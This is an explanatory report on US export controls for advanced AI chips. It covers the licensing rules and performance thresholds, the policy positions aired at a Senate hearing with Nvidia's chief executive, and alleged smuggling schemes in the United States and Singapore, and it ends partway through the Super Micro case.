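# AI chip export controls: diversion to China and the competition for limited supply

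## What is restricted, and how an AI chip gets from factory to user

Since October 2022, the United States has required companies to get a license before sending its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to Chinese buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, issues the licenses. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS justified the restrictions by saying that advanced chips train AI models, which China could use to design weapons and run surveillance. Chinese users have still gained access to these chips, some through smuggling and others by renting computing time from data centers in other countries. Factories can make only a limited number of the chips, so a sale to China can leave an American buyer waiting. The rules therefore now include conditions about supply as well as security.

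### What an AI accelerator does

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Most of that work consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and the chip performs billions of these multiply-accumulate steps for every word the model handles. Nvidia's H100, which the company announced in 2022 and reporters still use as a point of comparison, has 528 small circuits that specialize in these steps. The supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood calculates in *peak FLOPS* that the whole chip completes about 495 trillion steps a second, since each circuit completes 512 steps per clock tick and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second.

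Circuits that fast sit idle unless data reaches them quickly, so the processor is placed beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The H100 has five stacks, which hold 80 gigabytes and deliver about 3 terabytes a second, according to NVIDIA (2022).

Training a model means running it over a huge body of text, measuring its errors and adjusting the parameters a little each time. One chip cannot do this for a large model in any useful time. In a datasheet for the H100, NVIDIA projected that a cluster of H100s would train a model with 395 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 20 hours, and that a cluster of A100s, the previous generation, would take seven days. The company's chart goes up to 8,000 chips. If the 20-hour figure is for a cluster of that size, the job takes 160,000 chip-hours, or about eighteen years on a single H100. A single H100 also could not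 hold the model, which takes up 790 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, roughly ten times the chip's memory. The training times are the seller's projections, not measurements, but their order of magnitude explains a good deal about export controls, because someone training a large model gains little from a few dozen stray chips but a lot from several thousand wired together.

### From the designer to the data center

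Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, both based in California, design accelerators but don't manufacture them. Nvidia sends the design of its H100 accelerator to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). TSMC prints the design onto silicon wafers, fitting 80 billion transistors on a piece of silicon measuring 814 square millimeters. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the memory. A packager then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC does much of this advanced packaging under the name CoWoS, and specialist assembly and test companies do some of it. A shortage of memory or packaging can limit output no matter how much silicon the foundry produces.

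Server makers such as Super Micro Computer, another Californian company, mount several finished accelerators, usually eight, in one machine with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. They sell the servers to data center operators, either directly or through distributors and resellers. The operators include large cloud companies and "neoclouds", which Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes as firms that rent computing power to clients, including clients whom US controls bar from buying the chips. The engineers who train models on the chips may work in a different country from the data center.

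Ownership and location change at different points along this route. Usually TSMC makes the chip to Nvidia's order, Nvidia sells it to a server maker or distributor, and the server maker sells the finished machine to an operator, though contracts vary. The operator's customers buy computing time, not hardware, so the sales stop there. The chip starts in Taiwan, may cross a border for server assembly and may cross another to reach the data center. It does not have to enter the United States unless it is licensed for China under the rule that BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) in January. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of those chips before export, so an H200 (the H100's successor) travels from Taiwan to the United States and then back across the Pacific.

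Information about a chip can be lost at each handover. A foundry may not control the final packaging, and its contract may forbid it to analyze the customer's design file (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A customer can therefore order a piece of silicon with slightly fewer transistors than the number that triggers extra checks, then pay a different company to package it into a product above the legal limit. In January 2025 BIS responded by requiring foundries and packagers to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled unless BIS has vetted the designer or packager, or the transaction meets other set conditions. The designer also has limited knowledge of what happens to a chip after its sale to a server maker or a neocloud. On smuggling, Nvidia's defenders say the company cannot track every product it has sold, according to *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite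 rules to stop them*, a Reuters report in Business Standard.

### How the licensing works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on which goods need an export license, depending on their destination and recipient. BIS writes them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations list controlled goods by number, with advanced AI chips under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090, so a controlled chip stays controlled after it is installed in a server.

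A license is BIS's permission for a transaction. An export from the United States can need one, as can a reexport from one foreign country to another or a transfer to a new user or use within a foreign country. A sale between two companies in Kuala Lumpur can therefore fall under US law. Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a buyer, place or use for which US rules did not authorize its export.

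An export that needs a license may still be approved, depending largely on the standard that BIS applies to the application. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they decide each application on its merits. Small differences between applications can change the standard. Under the January 2026 rule, an application to export an H200 from the United States to a buyer in China can get case-by-case review, but an application to send the same chip to that buyer's subsidiary in a third country faces a presumption of denial.

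The subsidiary gets this treatment because of Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list contains China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to a TechCrunch count cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Hong Kong counts as part of China, and the chip rules add Macau by name. Since 2023 the chip rules have applied to companies that are headquartered in a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever they operate.

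The Entity List restricts exports to named foreign organizations instead of whole countries. Organizations on the list may not receive controlled goods without a license, and BIS usually reviews applications to supply them under a presumption of denial. In November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six of its affiliates. US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed for more than two years over suspected diversion to China.

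That listing set off an argument about why American law applies to a chip made in Taiwan. It applies through the foreign direct product rules. BIS explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that it claims jurisdiction over certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools, but only for particular combinations of product, destination, user and use. The rules have a strong effect on advanced chips because a foundry would find it extremely hard to make one without American technology.

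Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, argued that the Megaspeed listing would do almost nothing to stop the company from buying Nvidia processors. BIS had listed Megaspeed without "Footnote 4", which extends the Entity List to foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes the great majority of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate foreign direct product rule already covers advanced accelerators worldwide, whoever the buyer is. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that BIS kept that worldwide scope in its November rule. The counterargument looks right for chips of the H100's class, which would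 limit McGuire's concern to chips below the performance threshold.

### Total processing performance

The threshold rests on a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it in the 2023 rule as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations, one multiplication and one addition, so 2 × MacTOPS is simply the headline speed on a datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers that go into the multiplication. A chip that works at several bit lengths takes its highest score.

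Nvidia's preliminary 2022 specifications for the H100 list 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 500 MacTOPS, so its TPP is 2 × 500 × 16 = 16,000. The TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, which are half as long but processed twice as fast. Lockwood's more exact speed of 989.4 trillion operations a second gives a TPP of about 15,830. Nvidia also advertises 2,000 trillion operations a second at 16 bits for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. BIS rightly disregards that figure, because the chip does no additional arithmetic.

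A chip falls into the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. The older A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, just above the threshold. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into this class if its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters, and the H100's is about 20. The density test catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could otherwise install in larger numbers. A second, lower band covers data center chips that fall somewhat short of these thresholds.

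Officials now use TPP to measure whole data centers as well. The November 2026 rule on rented computing sets a limit of 12 million, which equals 750 H100s at 16,000 each. TPP measures peak arithmetic but not memory, so the H200 scores about the same as the H100 even though its memory is larger and faster. The January 2026 rule has a separate ceiling on memory bandwidth.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

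- October 7, 2022: BIS began to require a license for exports to China of chips above a set performance threshold. It added foreign direct product rules to cover chips made abroad.
- October 2023: BIS revised the thresholds and caught the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China to fall just below the old ones. It also widened the license requirement to more countries, including some in the Middle East, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate.
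- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.
- December 2025: President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China, and in January 2026 BIS moved such applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. By May 2026 officials had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Approval did not guarantee continued sales, and by mid-November Nvidia had stopped, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported.
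- November 19, 2026: BIS put into force *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licenses for five countries with a high risk of diversion, among them Singapore and Malaysia. The text has "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.

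The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for eighteen months after the government abandoned it. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while still letting trusted countries and companies get large numbers of chips. The rule combined the worldwide license requirement with exceptions for low-risk buyers, and also controlled the parameters of some advanced AI models. Most of its requirements were to take effect on May 15, 2025. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and BIS abandoned the rule days before that date without replacing it.

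Reuters, in the article that Business Standard carried, blames this gap for the growth of data centers in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power. It is hard to know how much of that growth the rule would have prevented, given its exceptions. Parts of the rule had restated older BIS guidance, and the law firm Morrison Foerster notes that it was unclear whether those parts still applied. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. It removed the control on model parameters and a program for approving trusted data centers, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. BIS is taking comments on the new rule until mid-January 2027.

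## The main positions on controls, sales and priority for American buyers

On December 3, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for three hours about how the company's chips reach China. Huang had resigned in November after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed whom US officials suspect of being a Chinese intelligence asset. He says he never believed she was one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days after he resigned, following lobbying of the directors by President Trump. The scandal soured both parties in Congress on Nvidia, but the arguments about chip controls predate it and would continue without it. Five positions recur, and several of the main figures hold more than one.

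### Deny the chips and enforce the ban

Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, wants to keep advanced chips and the equipment that makes them out of China. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wants to bar the newest chips by law.

Supporters of denying chips to China think Chinese developers lack accelerators more than they lack engineers or money. Leasing by Chinese companies abroad gives this some support. They lease about 65 percent of the data center capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global estimate in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. They would have less reason to do that if they had enough good chips at home, although some of the capacity may serve customers outside China.

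Supporters can also argue that an incomplete ban is still worth having. In a Texas case last year, investigators broke up a ring that had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. Smugglers who have to disguise chips this way will find it hard to assemble a large training cluster. How hard is unclear, since prosecutors this year charged three people affiliated with a California company with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars.

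The case also rests on the claim that chips get through because people who could have stopped them did not try hard enough, and much of the blame falls on Nvidia. Huang said in a November 2025 interview that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Yet he told the senators that he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", and that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Huang said he learned of the listing later but could not recall when. Teter testified privately to two House committees the day before the hearing. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia had probably had "controls like a video game chip making company", as KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen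 Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reported.

Warren also blames the government. Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the Justice Department then took over the case, according to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues summarize. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Warren told the hearing that the administration "had the tools to stop these chips" and asked why it had not used them. Rush Doshi, who directed China affairs on President Biden's National Security Council, said the controversy around Huang drove the November rule on rented computing, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. If he is right, officials could have written the rule earlier, which gives Warren's criticism some support. Chris McGuire also faults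 the government over the Megaspeed listing, attributing the gap to a drafting choice that officials could reverse.

Warren backs three bills to close the gaps. Banks's AI Overwatch Act would stop chipmakers from selling China anything in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against renting. The Chip Security Act would make exporters fit advanced chips with a means of tracking their location or monitoring inventory, and the MATCH Act would tighten controls on the machines Chinese factories need to make their own chips. Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed on the day of the hearing to let all three into the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Lau and colleagues described the AI Overwatch ban as permanent a few days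 earlier, so its length may have changed in the negotiations.

Scott, a South Carolina Republican, said in his opening statement, "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Warren seems to have overstated one part of the case when she told the hearing that Nvidia had "sold nearly a million advanced chips to China". Licensing records that Mast released, which cover only approvals, show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 11. None of those had shipped by May. Nvidia may have delivered some before it stopped selling the H200, and Warren may have been counting weaker chips from earlier years.

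### Sell older chips under conditions

In December 2025 President Trump decided to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, and BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) set out the terms five weeks later. An applicant must show that the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and that the Chinese buyer has compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers. These conditions are in addition to the laboratory test in the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, said that sales on these terms "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

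Supporters of licensed H200 sales to China base their case partly on software and money. Engineers who train models on Nvidia chips write their code for Nvidia's tools, and they would have to rewrite and retest much of it to switch to another maker's chips. A Chinese company that can buy H200s lawfully therefore has a reason to stay with Nvidia, and its payments help fund Nvidia's next design when they might otherwise have funded a Chinese one. The US government also keeps some hold over the buyer, because BIS can refuse the next license.

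Eastland reports that Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Nvidia's newer chips from China, both the Blackwell generation and the Vera Rubin generation it now sells. This limit is the strongest feature of the position, because Chinese buyers get a product good enough to keep them from switching while American developers stay a generation or two ahead.

The H200 is an older chip, but it is still far above the threshold for the most tightly controlled class, and a developer who can buy enough of them can make up some of the gap with newer chips. The choice of buyers is also a problem. Officials approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and half as many for Alibaba, and the Pentagon now has both companies on a list of firms it links to China's military. Supporters of the sales would have to say either that the list is too broad or that keeping such companies on American chips justifies the help the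 chips give them.

The promised benefits of selling to China have barely had a chance to appear. Chinese engineers can't become dependent on chips they haven't received, and Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. According to Eastland, weaker chips still brought in $2.4 billion there in the quarter that ended in October, far less than Trump's decision seemed to allow.

### Controls that strengthen Chinese rivals

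Huang goes further than the administration. On an earnings call in 2025, he complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry". He also argued that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad and weakens America's position", The Korea Times reported.

Huang gave the fullest version of the argument to House members on December 1, 2026, in a statement that CBS News published as *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. He argued that chip companies get better by selling chips, because customers pay for the next design, find faults in the current one and write software that attracts more customers. In his account, keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that also makes AI chips, "a protected home market" where it can improve in this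 way without competing against Nvidia. Huawei can then use the profits and experience it gains at home to sell abroad, and its equipment spreads Chinese standards. Huang compared this to 5G mobile networks, where in his view the United States let China take the lead. He also argued that the US government is better able to decide who gets the best AI hardware if the world's AI runs on American hardware, which should interest supporters of controls.

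Huang told the same committees that not every sale should go ahead and that "national security must set the boundaries", but he disputes where those boundaries should be.

A separate argument against strict controls is that nobody can enforce them. Huang's testimony supports a weaker claim, that enforcement is difficult. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) quotes him telling Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026) quotes his explanation that "the supply chain is very complicated". In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had come to recognize that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He asked for a partnership between industry and government, which suggests he does not consider enforcement hopeless.

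Nvidia has moved in the same direction. An industry group it belongs to used to say that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. Three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where processors are for US government audits. Nvidia can hardly argue that tracking can't work when it sells a working tracking system, though it can still argue that determined smugglers will get around it.

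The two arguments are in some tension. Huawei's home market is protected only to the extent that Nvidia's chips stay out of it. If smugglers and foreign data centers are supplying Chinese companies on a large scale, those companies are still using American hardware, and the controls shelter Huawei less than Huang fears. If the controls hold, they do shelter Huawei, but they also leave Chinese AI developers short of chips, as intended. Huang could reply that large, visible Chinese companies will not build on smuggled chips and will turn to Huawei regardless. That may be true of chips they own, but it doesn't apply to chips they rent in foreign data centers.

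Nvidia would earn a great deal from winning this argument, which is a reason to look for evidence beyond Huang's word. Chinese experts told the Global Times, a state newspaper, that American curbs would not stop the steady development of the country's AI, but people in China have their own reasons for saying so, and their statements don't supply that evidence.

### American buyers first

Before the AI Overwatch Act, Banks also proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies first call on AI chips before sellers could send any to China. The reasoning is that while American customers are waiting, each chip sent to China is one that someone else would have used.

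This argument is more modest than the one for denial, and in some ways easier to defend. A senator can accept it without believing that Chinese models threaten anybody, that the H200 is too powerful to export, or that smuggling is widespread. It requires only that American buyers are waiting for chips. The January 2026 rule already applies a milder form of the principle by requiring applicants to show that exports will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. Under that rule, the seller makes the case in a license application, whereas Banks's bill would have given the buyers a claim of their own.

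Nvidia, with White House support, led the lobbying that got the GAIN AI Act removed from last year's defense bill. Huang told reporters at the time that the act would be "detrimental" to the United States. By December 2026 he was telling Congress that "America should always have access to the most advanced chips first", and in larger numbers than any other country. Banks told him that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill, and asked whether he now supported it. Huang said he did not recall his earlier comment and did not know the details of the bill.

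The two men may be further apart than the exchange made them sound. Huang's principle covers "the most advanced chips", which Nvidia is already barred from selling to China, so accepting it costs the company little there. The bill would have mattered most for chips that can be sold to China, such as the H200. Banks's case depends on whether an H200 for a Chinese buyer really delays a Blackwell or a Rubin for an American one, which in turn depends on how much memory, packaging and factory time the products share.

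### Objections to American reach

Other governments object more to the United States telling people in other countries what to do with the chips after a sale than to what it sells.

China's objection is the broadest. After the Commerce Department announced the rule on rented computing, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson accused Washington of having "arbitrarily interfered" in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", using the latter term for a state applying its laws beyond its borders. Despite the rhetoric, China has a real point. When a Chinese company rents servers from a Malaysian one, neither party is American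 and the servers stay in Malaysia. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University added that the department had issued the rule hastily and under domestic political pressure. Doshi, who has no reason to help Beijing, had said something similar about the rule's timing.

The countries that chips pass through are more accommodating than China, and they complain mostly that they are asked to help without getting help in return. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told reporters in late November, "We do not enforce America's export controls," though he said he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around them. He said that Megaspeed's chips never entered Singapore. American and Singaporean officials had inspected the company's premises together in 2025 and questioned Alice Huang, but Singapore could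 not find enough evidence to charge her. Its authorities now say they "received limited information or assistance" from the Americans in that investigation, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

Malaysia has a similar problem with information. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked Washington for a list of the companies that import Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysia has required a permit to re-export American AI chips since July 2025, but it doesn't require a license to import AI chips, and it doesn't make data centers disclose their customers. Someone in Washington could reasonably say that Malaysia can add both requirements itself.

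Malaysian ministers now accept the American rules in principle. "We will comply," said the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The government plans to notify 117 approved data center projects of the requirements once Washington officially communicates them, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Estimates so far suggest that complying would do limited economic harm. In the worst case considered by the Malaysian bank CIMB, the new rules would take 0.19 percentage points off the country's economic growth in 2027.

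On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He refused any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. His refusal concerns factories, while the November rule covers chips that data centers import, so the two don't conflict directly, though they may later if Washington asks for more.

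It is unclear whether the EAR cover renting computing power abroad. They control exports, reexports and transfers, and an engineer in Shanghai who rents time on a server in Johor does not take delivery of anything. On one reading, renting is a service and falls outside the regulations. BIS clearly can regulate chip sales, so it has partly avoided this problem by requiring a license when the buyer is a data center that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A license requirement is harder to justify for servers that are already running. Data centers abroad that serve Chinese AI companies have 90 days to obtain licenses. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would restrict access through cloud services by statute. The AI Overwatch Act would also cover renting.

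### Which positions fit together

Denying chips to China is compatible with giving American buyers priority, and Banks supports both. A total ban on sales to China would make a priority rule unnecessary, but the AI Overwatch Act, as Eastland describes it, bars only Blackwell-class chips, so a priority rule would still apply to the H200 and anything weaker.

The same detail puts Banks closer to Trump than the tone of the hearing suggested. Both want Blackwell chips kept from China. They disagree partly about the H200 and partly about who decides, since Trump can change a licensing policy at will but would need Congress to change a law. Warren, who describes one of her aims as not sending chips to China, is further from Trump than Banks is.

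Selling older chips to China is also compatible with giving American buyers priority, as the January rule shows. Huang now combines most of these positions. He wants to sell to China, wants Americans to get the newest chips first, and has agreed to track chips abroad. The governments of Singapore and Malaysia are willing to act against smuggling but object to particular American demands. Someone who thinks BIS has no authority over rented servers could still support every measure against smuggling, because smuggling involves moving goods.

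Supporters of denial want Chinese developers to go without American chips, while Trump and Huang want them to keep buying from America. A government can deny some chips and sell others, as Washington does now, but it can't do both with the same chip. Which chips it should sell depends on factual questions that the two sides answer differently.

### The disputed questions

- How many restricted chips reach China, and how does that compare with what Chinese companies buy legally or make themselves? A small leak would mean that the ban is doing most of its job. A large one would weaken the case for denial as the government now practices it, and would also weaken Huang's claim that the ban gives Huawei a market to itself.
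- Can anyone find the leaks? The Chip Security Act assumes that tracking will work on chips whose owners would prefer to hide them. Huang says the problem is too complex for a company alone, and Malaysia's government does not know who its importers are. If neither tracking nor inspection can find a diverted server, enforcement can't improve much, however determined the officials are.
- Does renting a chip matter as much as owning it? A tenant can train a model on rented chips and take the model home, but the landlord can end the lease and the American government can put pressure on the landlord. Those who think the two are equivalent see the data centers of Southeast Asia as a gap at least as serious as smuggling. Others might prefer to have Chinese developers renting where Washington has some influence.
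- Is production really limited, and by what? The case for putting American buyers first fails if Nvidia can make H200s for China without taking memory, packaging or factory space from the chips Americans have ordered. It is strong if the two come off the same lines.
- Does denial speed up Chinese chipmaking? Huang's argument needs more than growth at Huawei, because the Chinese government might have paid for a domestic industry whatever Washington did. The question is how much faster Chinese output grows with the controls than it would have grown without them, and whether the increase is larger than the supply that the controls take away.

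## How restricted chips are smuggled into China

Prosecutors in the United States, Taiwan and Singapore have described similar schemes in separate cases over smuggled AI chips. A front company outside China orders servers and tells the seller that it will use them itself, and the order papers name it as the "end user". The server maker ships them to a country where, until November 2026, buyers didn't need a US license. Someone then repacks or relabels the servers and sends them on to China, sometimes through Hong Kong. Brokers or resellers handle the last delivery, and they may have found the Chinese customer before the front company placed its order.

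Most of these steps look like ordinary trade. The scheme becomes a crime under US law when someone lies about the destination or sends the goods on. US law has little practical effect on what happens after that. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Chinese vendors are free to sell restricted chips at home, and that Chinese universities and research institutes have bought them openly, some as recently as November 2026. These purchases are good evidence that the chips reach China, but they don't show how the chips got there.

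Sellers have two main safeguards. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify where and how they will use the machines and to accept in-person inspections. Commerce Department officials also carry out some inspections.

Much of what follows is allegation. One Texas businessman and his company have pleaded guilty. Prosecutors have charged other people in Texas, New York, Taiwan and Singapore. No prosecutor had publicly charged Megaspeed by early December 2026.

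### False buyers in Texas and Singapore

Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports on October 10, 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China, and authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for February 18, 2026.

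Prosecutors charged two other men in the same investigation, which they called Operation Gatekeeper. Fanyue Gong owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. Gong's alleged associates bought chips through straw purchasers, people who buy for a hidden customer, and claimed the chips were for Americans or buyers in countries that needed no license. Workers at several US warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "Sandkyan", a company that didn't exist, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabeled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company and agreed to tell them not to mention that the chips were going to China. After federal agents detained some of the equipment, he allegedly helped work out a story to get it released.

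Gong faced up to 10 years in prison for conspiring to smuggle goods, and Yuan up to 20 for conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act. Both were in custody and presumed innocent when the Justice Department announced the case in December 2025.

The department attributes the $160 million to Hsu and others, and alleges that Gong and Yuan "independently conspired" with people at the logistics company and at a Chinese AI company. It is therefore unclear how much of the $160 million went through the Sandkyan warehouses, although news reports often describe all the chips as falsely labeled. The total also includes attempted exports, so some of the chips may never have reached China.

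The check that failed in Texas was the buyer's declaration. A sale inside the United States needs no export license, so a seller who believes that the customer is American has no reason to contact BIS. The next chance to catch the goods is at the border, where a form describes them as computer parts and officials have far too many boxes to open. Officials did stop at least one shipment. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) noted that on the day the department announced the case, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The H200, one of the two chips Hsu had smuggled, could soon be exported there with a license.

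Prosecutors in Singapore also allege false statements about the end user. Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls, so they charged the defendants with defrauding the companies that sold the servers. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*, the main allegation is that between November 2023 and February 2025 executives of the Aperia group of companies told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. The first charges that named suppliers accused two of the executives of promising that nobody else would get the goods, according to CNA's *2 men charged with fraud over alleged movement of Nvidia chips*.

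Singapore police began investigating after an anonymous tip. They arrested nine people in February 2025 and charged three of them. Prosecutors charged Aperia's finance chief in April 2026, according to Reuters' *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud*, and added charges of fraud and money laundering in July. The police froze a bungalow worth S$55 million and about S$1 million in bank accounts. In November they charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 counts of acquiring the proceeds of crime.

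The charges against Shi contain the most specific evidence about Aperia's role. Two companies he helped run bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, for more than $100 million, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, which relays the local press. If that is right, Aperia was reselling hundreds of servers that its suppliers believed it was keeping for its own use.

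It is less clear where the servers ended up. They left Singapore for Malaysia, and when Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, addressed whether they then went elsewhere, he said in March 2025 that "we do not know for certain at this point". The authorities have said only that the servers may contain Nvidia chips. Aperia's former chief executive, Alan Wei Zhaolun, faces 11 charges, and his lawyers told The Straits Times that he and three companies will contest all of them. Shi is due back in court on January 4, 2027.

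American suspicion of Singapore grew partly out of Nvidia's billing figures. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's billings in one quarter, making it the biggest buyer after the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*. A minister told parliament in February 2025 that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Many companies place orders through Singapore offices for data centers elsewhere, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure smuggling. But it means that a Singapore billing address is nearly useless as evidence of where a server is.

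### Dummy servers in the Super Micro case

In the largest American case, prosecutors allege that executives of the server maker Super Micro helped write the false declarations. According to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), prosecutors filed the indictment against three men on March 17, 2026, and a Manhattan court unsealed it two days later. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was a senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company confirmed its connection to the three and stressed that it was not a defendant.

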